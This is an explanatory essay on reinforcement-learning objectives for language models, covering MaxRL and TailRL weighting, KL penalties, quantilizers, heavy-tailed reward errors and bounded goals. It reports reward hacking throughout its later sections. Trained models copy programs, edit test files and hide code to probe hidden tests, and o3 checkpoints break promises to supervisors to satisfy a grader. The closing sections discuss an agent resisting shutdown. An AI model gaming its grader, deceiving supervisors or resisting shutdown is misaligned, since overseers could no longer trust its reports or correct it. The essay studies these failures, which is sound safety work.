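Developers can train a language model directly to maximise its chance of success. For a maths problem with a known answer, or a program with a set of tests, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the model's attempt and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then the pass rate p, the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. Developers don't have to invent an optimality variable, because success is a real event that the training software records.

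### Average pass rate or average log pass rate

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over the training problems. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a statistical model, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If we treat the checker accepting an answer to every problem as the observed data, maximum likelihood maximises the average of ln p.

For a single problem the two goals are equivalent, because ln p rises whenever p does. When there are several problems, the choice of goal can change which improvement is worth more. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01 on two problems, and further training could raise either the first to 1.0 or the second to 0.05.

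| Pass rates | Average of p | Average of ln p | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.01 (now) | 0.455 | −2.36 | 0.009 |
| 1.0 and 0.01 | 0.505 | −2.30 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.475 | −1.55 | 0.045 |

The average of p favours perfecting the easy problem, while the average of ln p favours the hard one. The average of p is the chance of passing one problem picked at random. The average of ln p ranks models by the product of their pass rates, which is the chance of passing every problem with one attempt at each. Someone who asks a single question cares about the first probability, and hardly anyone needs a model to pass every problem in the training set. The case for the logarithm therefore depends mostly on how it affects learning.

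### Learning from rare successes

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The gradient of ln p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so maximum likelihood gives a weight of 100 to a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 and a weight of about 1.1 to one with a pass rate of 0.9.

This weight is related to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a pass rate of 0.01 has a pass@100 of 0.63. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of p. Dividing by k and adding up over all k gives a geometric series:

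Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k = [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] ∇p = (1/p) ∇p = ∇ ln p.

Maximum likelihood thus improves the chance of success for every number of tries, with less weight on larger numbers of tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves only the chance of success on a single try.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) turns this identity into a training method, MaxRL. The model makes N attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the successful ones. The ordinary method divides the total adjustment by N, while MaxRL divides it by the number of successes. With 16 attempts, a single success gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16, and each of eight successes gets 1/8 instead of 1/16. If every attempt fails, training skips the problem. Dividing by the number of successes averages over only the successful attempts, so MaxRL is another case of conditioning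 on success.

Extra attempts usually only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also change the objective. In the version that Tajwar and colleagues used, N attempts capture only the first N − 1 terms of the series. The table gives the resulting weights for 16 attempts and includes GRPO, a widely used method that divides by the standard deviation of a problem's rewards.

| Pass rate | Ordinary | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Maximum likelihood |
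|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives a nearly solved problem as much weight as a nearly hopeless one. MaxRL doesn't, but with 16 attempts it gives the hardest problems far less than their full weight. *SERA* (2026) points out that this shortfall can also change the direction of the combined update and examines how to divide a fixed number of attempts among problems to control it.

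Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also compute maximum likelihood exactly. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely matched the exact method, while ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress from a low initial pass rate. They then trained a small model on a million mazes and compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, a standard method that maximises average reward. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 attempts beat GRPO with 128.

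On a fixed set of school maths problems, a model with 360 million parameters learned faster at first with GRPO and RLOO than with MaxRL. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. With a single try, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks. With many tries, it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO often did worse than the untrained model.

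### Rewards that are not pass or fail

Some tasks have graded rewards, such as how much faster a program runs or how close a click lands to a button. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) turns such rewards into success events with thresholds. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the average reward is the chance of beating a threshold drawn uniformly from that range, which is the target view with a flat density. The paper's method, TailRL, instead averages the logarithm of the chance of beating each threshold, which puts more weight on levels that the model rarely reaches. The identity above still holds, with the expected best reward from k attempts in place of pass@k. When every reward is 0 or 1, all thresholds define the same event and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

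In practice, the attempts that clear a threshold share the credit for it equally. Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, three share it from there to 0.5, and the best attempt gets all of it above 0.5. Their weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65. If weights were proportional to reward, the best attempt would get about 0.45 instead of 0.65.

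TailRL helped most when good outcomes were rare. In one experiment, models initially found a shortest path through a maze between 0.01% and 1% of the time. TailRL learned reliably even from the weakest starting points, while GRPO and RLOO did not, and the differences narrowed when early successes were more common. In another experiment, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to click the right element in a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one try, but TailRL succeeded more often with more tries. It needed only 8 tries with the smaller model and 4 with the larger to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024.

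### What it costs to keep rare solutions

Reinforcement learning often makes a model better with one try but worse with many, because the model concentrates on solutions it already finds easily. Researchers call this sharpening. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derived the best possible policy for pass@k when training also includes a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. It has the same form as the posterior in control as inference, with the starting model as the prior, but the temperature now differs between problems:

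α_eff = α / (k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹),

where p\* is the pass rate of the best policy itself. Easy problems get a high temperature, so training barely changes them. The table shows the best pass rates for α = 0.5.

| Starting pass rate | Best policy for pass@1 | Best policy for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.901 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Matrenok and colleagues use this result to adapt existing training methods. They estimate once the starting model's pass rate on each problem, calculate the temperatures or equivalent changes to the rewards, and otherwise train as usual. One version needs a single new attempt per problem at each step and performed about as well as a specialised pass@k method that needs at least k.

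They trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on competition maths and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition that took place after both starting models were built. The gains from training for pass@1 shrank as the number of tries grew. Training for pass@2 or pass@4 usually gave a smaller gain with one try but a larger gain with many.

A simple example shows why there can be a trade-off. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, one that always solves the first nine of ten problems and another that solves only the tenth. If the model always uses the first strategy, the average pass rate is highest, at 0.9, but the model never solves the tenth problem. The average of ln p is highest if the model uses the first strategy 90% of the time. This lowers the average pass rate to 0.82, but with 20 tries at each problem the model solves 99% of them on average, instead of 90%.

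Liu (2026) proved a general version of this in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in the average pass rate lowers the pass rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success solve the hardest problems, the original model overtakes the trained one given enough tries.

The proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, and the trade-off can disappear if one strategy is a good substitute for the others. Tajwar and colleagues' models did better than the untrained model when given one try and, in most tests, when given many. Either Liu's conditions did not hold for these models, or the untrained model would have needed even more tries to match them.

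### How much the logarithm helps

Treating a correct answer as an event with a likelihood gave researchers a reason to use the weight 1/p and linked training to repeated attempts. The method requires a one-line change to standard training code. The image experiment shows that it approximates maximum likelihood as intended. The other experiments suggest that it is most useful when correct answers are rare, or when someone will sample many answers and can recognise a good one.

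Evidence from other groups is more mixed. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) used the same weighting to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs that a computer can verify. In early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, Yang saw no large or consistent difference from GRPO's weighting.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many weightings on programming problems. They found that hard problems give more informative but noisier updates, since the model rarely solves them. Extra weight on hard problems helped a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 32-billion-parameter model did better with the focus on medium ones. Their method starts with hard problems and shifts towards medium ones as the model improves, and it reached its best single-try accuracy sooner than any fixed weighting they tried. Maximum likelihood gives a principled weighting, but the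 best weighting for learning seems to depend on the model and the stage of training.

### When the checker accepts but the task is not done

These methods raise the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts. On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, only about one accepted attempt in 900 is bad. On a problem it solves 0.1% of the time, the pass rate is 1.1%, and ten out of eleven accepted attempts are bad. Maximum likelihood gives the second problem a weight of about 91, so it puts the most emphasis on problems where acceptance is the weakest evidence of success. Flawed checkers also limit the value of repeated attempts. Tajwar and colleagues calculate that MaxRL needs between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to find a correct answer, but this assumes a perfect checker.

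Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured a gap between passing tests and doing the task. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was the speedup, or 0 if the new program gave wrong results. Before training, 23.5% of attempts were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were both correct and faster.

Models trained with GRPO or RLOO learned to copy the original program, so more than 98% of their attempts passed every test. They would have scored almost perfectly on the tests alone, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was typically no faster than the original.

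In this case the reward did measure speed, but the models learned to copy, which earned a safe reward of 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs, but its average reward of 2.92 was higher than that of GRPO and RLOO, even though those methods are supposed to maximise average reward. Its best attempts out of 1,024 were on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

It is harder to tell whether a model is trying to do the task or to satisfy its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, since both lead to the same behaviour when the grader works well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code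 and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader over users.

Changing only the belief about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learns that graders reward a certain style may infer that users like it too and adopt it for the users' sake. Setting the grader against another party rules out that possibility.

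The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly than earlier ones did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

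The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also reports a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
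|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the model also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint was therefore most honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership did not want it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, although it had trouble with a model trained to please users. The main evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. Still, the late checkpoint's results are hard to explain if that checkpoint was simply trying to do what its developers wanted.

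They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files, an act that moves its own target. In one, swapping the preferences of the grader and the other party changed how often the model used a particular coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, the change rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as a specific trick.

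Similar behaviour occurs in publicly available models. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

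## Whether staying close to a prior makes an optimiser safer

Because graders make mistakes, developers often limit how far a model can move to earn a high score. They usually add a KL penalty for departing from the starting model, which acts as a trusted prior. They hope the trained model will keep the prior's good behaviour while earning more reward.

### Fine-tuning as inference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a language model learns to score well with the reward model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and π(x) the probability that the trained model does. Training maximises

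E[r(x)] − α KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the divergence of the trained model from the original.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this amounts to variational inference. The posterior is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As in the earlier derivation of reward plus entropy, we can rewrite the objective in terms of the divergence from the posterior:

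E[r(x)] − α KL(π ‖ π₀) = α ln Z − α KL(π ‖ π\*).

The best policy is therefore the posterior itself.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose a model gives three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Moving probability to the third reply raises the average reward, so a pure maximiser gives only that reply. The posterior at α = 0.1 gives the three replies probabilities of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, because the penalty grows faster as the probabilities move further from their original values.

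Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have observed it in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models produced repetitive or less fluent text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a KL penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse without removing it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. It proposes instead dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

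The inference view also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. For example, a developer who wants a model that never curses can condition on the output containing no curse. Outputs without curses keep their relative probabilities, and the developer can sample from this posterior by discarding any output with a curse and trying again. But a perfect approximation doesn't help if the target is bad, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit errors in a reward model.

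### A ceiling on unlikely outputs

Conditioning limits the damage that a mistaken reward can do. If the success event S has a prior probability of q, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | S) = π₀(x) P(S | x) / q ≤ π₀(x) / q,

because P(S | x) is at most 1. No output becomes more than 1/q times likelier.

The KL-penalised posterior has a similar limit if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the posterior unchanged and gives each output a probability of optimality of exp((r − 1)/α). This probability is at least exp(−1/α), so q is also at least exp(−1/α), and no output becomes more than exp(1/α) times as likely as it was under the original model. The table applies this limit to a bad output that the original model produces one time in a million.

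| α | Largest possible increase | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | No useful limit |

The ceiling also applies to the total probability of all bad outputs, even if the reward model gives them all the maximum reward. The actual probability is usually lower. For example, if the bad output has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0.5, the bad output's probability at α = 0.1 is 0.015%.

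A developer can get a similar guarantee without training by sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. A bad output can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so it is at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an agent around a ceiling of this kind and presented it at a 2016 workshop. The agent, called a quantilizer, ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a distribution over the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. The success event is that the action belongs to the best fraction q.

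Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and c(a) a cost that the designers failed to include in the utility function. If costs are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ (p(a)/q) c(a), summed over the best fraction, ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a), summed over all actions.

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. Taylor also proved that no other agent with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. To keep the guarantee for every possible cost, an agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. It therefore maximises expected utility by raising the highest-utility actions to that limit and never taking the others.

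Suppose that utilities in the trusted distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and its average utility is 0.95. A KL-penalised agent with α = 0.1 has about the same limit in this example, but its average utility is 0.90.

The best q depends on the trusted distribution's expected cost. *When to use quantilization* points out that varying q traces out the best available trade-offs between utility and guaranteed cost. If the expected cost is 0.01, the quantilizer in this example is guaranteed an average utility, net of cost, of at least 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q. This guarantee peaks at 0.86, when q ≈ 0.14. Imitating the trusted distribution (q = 1) guarantees 0.49, and picking from its best 1% (q = 0.01) guarantees about 0.

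*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas an agent that optimises as hard as possible may choose only among rotten ones. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer may avoid this problem too, since it is unlikely to build a maximiser if that almost never happens in the trusted distribution.

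MIRI describes two situations in which quantilizers do badly. The first is when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. These harms and benefits may roughly cancel in the trusted distribution, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping all the benefits. The second is when the agent makes many decisions. Picking from the best tenth of actions at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely.

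*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the harm from one decision doesn't depend on the others. This assumption fails for an agent that writes a program line by line, since every line can be harmless even though the whole program is a virus. Quantilizing over whole programs restores the guarantee, but the agent then has to search a vast number of possible programs for good ones.

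### When the prior only imitates someone trustworthy

The ceiling multiplies the prior probability of a bad output, so that probability must already be low. For a language model, the prior is usually another model that has learned to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that such a prior can give bad behaviour a much higher probability than the people it imitates would.

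Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but an imitator takes it one time in a thousand. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes the action that the person would never take.

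The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns prior weight to every computer program that might have produced the person's actions, favours shorter programs, and updates on what the person does. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new kind of event happens and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event, so the imitator can't rule out the longer one beforehand.

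If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. An agent that always makes the switch then has a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 21 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps little, because new events keep happening and some have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

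A strong enough penalty would still keep the switch unlikely. Suppose the reward for a whole run lies between 0 and 1, ordinary behaviour earns 0.5, and switching, which has a prior probability of one in a billion, earns 1. The posterior probability of switching is 0.002% at α = 0.05, but over 98% at α = 0.02. The theorem is a warning about moderate penalties, and developers who don't know the imitator's probability of switching can't tell whether their penalty is strong enough.

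Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the total KL divergence of its policy from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. Many of the trained teachers' replies were empty. When the student's reply was also empty, the reward model rated it neutral and gave it half the maximum reward.

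Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the teacher had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit of 20, a larger share of the teacher's replies were empty, although the average divergence per word was lower. Another language model rated the original teacher better than the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the limit of 10 and 89% at the limit of 20.

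A divergence of 10 means roughly that the prior would produce the behaviour once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, which suggests that the agent's behaviour had moved further from that of people than from Mixtral's. However, a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal strategies are simple.

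Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the prior. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the person being imitated. If one model puts an action at 0.3 and another at 0.01, the imitator uses 0.01. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so staying close to the imitator means staying at least as close to the person. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator well for large models. An agent held to what people might do may also forgo some superhuman performance.

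### Errors with heavy tails

The exp(1/α) ceiling assumes that rewards are bounded, but reward models often have no fixed maximum score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards of the form U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. It examines the case where X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

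In that case, a policy can have an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to 0 as we like. We can construct one by picking a threshold t and raising the probability of rewards above t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The table compares the KL divergence when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it is exp(−t) (a light tail).

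| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, very high rewards are rare but not rare enough for the penalty to matter. The model behaves as before almost all the time, so its outputs are no better on average, but its measured reward rises sharply. The Bayesian formula also fails, because the average of exp(U/α) is infinite and so no posterior exists.

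Conditioning on a reward above some threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the original model's as the threshold rises, because the outputs that pass a very high threshold are mostly those with the largest errors.

If the error and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the average true value without limit. This may not hold if the error depends on V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1. Even if these errors are light-tailed and average zero, they produce most of the very high rewards if their spread is wide enough. The average true value then returns to 0 as the reward threshold rises.

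Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the models' scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

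A bounded reward, such as the probability of a success event, prevents this failure. But Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a reward can be a mistake. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward but replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an adjustable order. Ito and Kashima used the same family to control attitudes to risk. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average of π(x)/π₀(x) under the trained model, so a few outputs that have become far likelier can make it large. For the heavy tail in the table, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as the threshold goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while KL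 divergence falls almost to 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a class of distributions that includes many heavy-tailed ones.

They tested the idea on a small language model. To create heavy tails, they raised the reward model's scores to powers as high as 10 while preserving their order, and used a stronger reward model to evaluate the results. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as training continued, whereas with Rényi penalties they rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared with unaltered scores, when a model learned to produce gibberish that a reward model scored highly. These results support the new penalty, but the theorem limits only the measured reward, and the stronger reward model used for evaluation could have errors of its own.

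### What developers do now

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards so that their models could change more, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Matrenok and colleagues also cite work on both sides.

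Ackermann and colleagues compared the options by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The table shows its true accuracy after training with rewards from either fixed rules or another language model as judge.

| Training | Rule-based reward | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
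| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made little difference with fixed rules but prevented a collapse with the judge. Models trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient penalty did better in both cases. It steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when their parameters change slightly, because a sharp peak in the reward is often an error. It would not guard against an error that raises the reward evenly over a wide region.

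The same researchers found that regularly replacing the prior with the current model often improved summaries. With this method, a billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, up from 62% with a fixed prior. But i rounds of this training have the same best policy as one round at temperature α/i, so the ceiling rises from exp(1/α) to exp(i/α). With α = 1, ten rounds raise it from 2.7 to 22,026. A low divergence from the latest prior is therefore weak evidence that the model has stayed close to the original.

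Actual training also only approximates the posterior. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that developers estimate the KL term from samples and clip extreme values, which adds an error that is not in the exact formula.

A strong penalty can stop a model from exploiting its reward, but it can also limit how much the model improves. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited a faulty grader in 49.8% of its attempts. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero, but the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's. This may be because the ceiling applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. If α = 1, a correct solution that starts with a probability of one in a million can't rise above 2.7 in a million.

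Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a similar reason. Such limits restrict all of an agent's planning, so the company doesn't expect them to justify the loss in performance. Training an agent only on short-term consequences is more targeted, because it removes the incentive for long, elaborate schemes without reducing short-term performance.

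Another option is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating outputs. Language models trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the pessimistic reward model was used instead, removing the penalty raised the win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, although the KL divergence from the original model rose from 11.6 to 114. Moving far from the prior did no harm in this test because the reward was reliable enough to follow.

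## Whether a pass-or-fail goal limits what an agent will do, and what it leaves out

A KL penalty restricts how an agent pursues its goal, but designers might also look for safety in the goal itself. An agent that earns a point for every paperclip always has a reason to make another, whereas an agent whose task is to make ten paperclips seems to have nothing left to do after the tenth. If so, a success event would give the agent a natural stopping point.

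### Why success is never certain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that an agent with a pass-or-fail goal would stop once it reached the goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to verify repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each test adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

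Bostrom returned to this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As John Danaher explains in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the agent has only uncertain perceptual evidence that it has reached its goal, so it should never give failure a probability of exactly zero. It might even build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed.

Nate Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This utility is bounded, but maximising its expected value makes the task open-ended. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to become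 surer. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

Mickey also cares about things the broom's utility leaves out. In Soares's illustrative list, a flooded workshop has a value of −10 and a death −1,000,000. The broom would accept either to raise the chance of a full cauldron from 0.99 to 0.999.

Mickey can't rely on switching the broom off, because that would lower the chance of a full cauldron, which gives the broom a reason to prevent it. Soares considers counting suspension as success whenever someone has pressed a suspend button. If the broom could fill the cauldron with probability 0.95 but suspend itself with probability 0.999, it would have a reason to get the button pressed. Adding a constant that makes the broom value both cases equally, whether or not the button is pressed, removes this incentive. However, the broom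 then plans as if nobody will press the button, and may approve an update that deletes the button's code.

### What makes an agent stop

Suppose that each further act costs the agent an amount c, measured on the same scale as the probability of success. The agent performs the act if

P(S after the act) − P(S before it) > c,

and stops when no available act passes this test. (If several acts help only in combination, it compares their joint gain with their total cost.)

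In the following example, the chance of success starts at 0.99 and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure.

| Check | Chance of success afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent checks once; with a penalty of 0.00001, it checks three times. With no penalty, it never stops checking, even though its utility can't exceed 1.

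By contrast, an agent with an unbounded utility can stop if its costs are high enough, so costs stop an agent whether or not its utility is bounded. For example, if every paperclip is worth 1 and the nth costs n/100, the agent makes about 100.

Because the chance of success cannot exceed 1, a small penalty on each act is enough to make the agent stop. Further gains in that chance add up to at most 1 − P(S), so an agent that loses c in utility for each act performs at most (1 − P(S))/c more of them. Starting from 0.99 with a penalty of 0.001, that is at most ten acts. By contrast, an agent with an unbounded utility that gains 1 for each paperclip and loses only 0.5 for making it goes on forever.

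A cost limits an agent only if the agent counts it. A flood is bad for Mickey, but it doesn't count against the broom's goal. Bostrom also expects the cost of resources to fall steeply as technology improves. For example, someone who could build a self-replicating space probe would pay for the first one and get the rest almost free.

Sometimes the goal itself gives the agent a reason to stop. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of knocking over the cauldron, the agent in the table stops after three checks, because a fourth would lower its chance of reaching the goal. Similarly, if an agent that had to make ten paperclips every year seized the world's factories to recount this year's, people might resist, which could keep it from making next year's. This risk protects people only as long as they are able to resist.

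A deadline also helps limit what an agent does. If the goal is for the cauldron to be full at noon, nothing the agent does afterward can change whether it succeeded, so it gains nothing from further checks. It is then indifferent between stopping and carrying on, unless carrying on is penalized. Before noon, however, it still has a reason to use everything within reach.

### Accepting a good enough chance

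The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing broom might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, so it would have no need to improve on a plan with a 96% chance.

According to Danaher, Bostrom answers that nothing guarantees the agent will choose a plan that a person would find natural. Carrying a few buckets has a 96% chance of success and flooding the workshop has a 99.9% chance, so both pass the threshold. To fully define a satisficer, we must also say how it chooses among the plans that pass.

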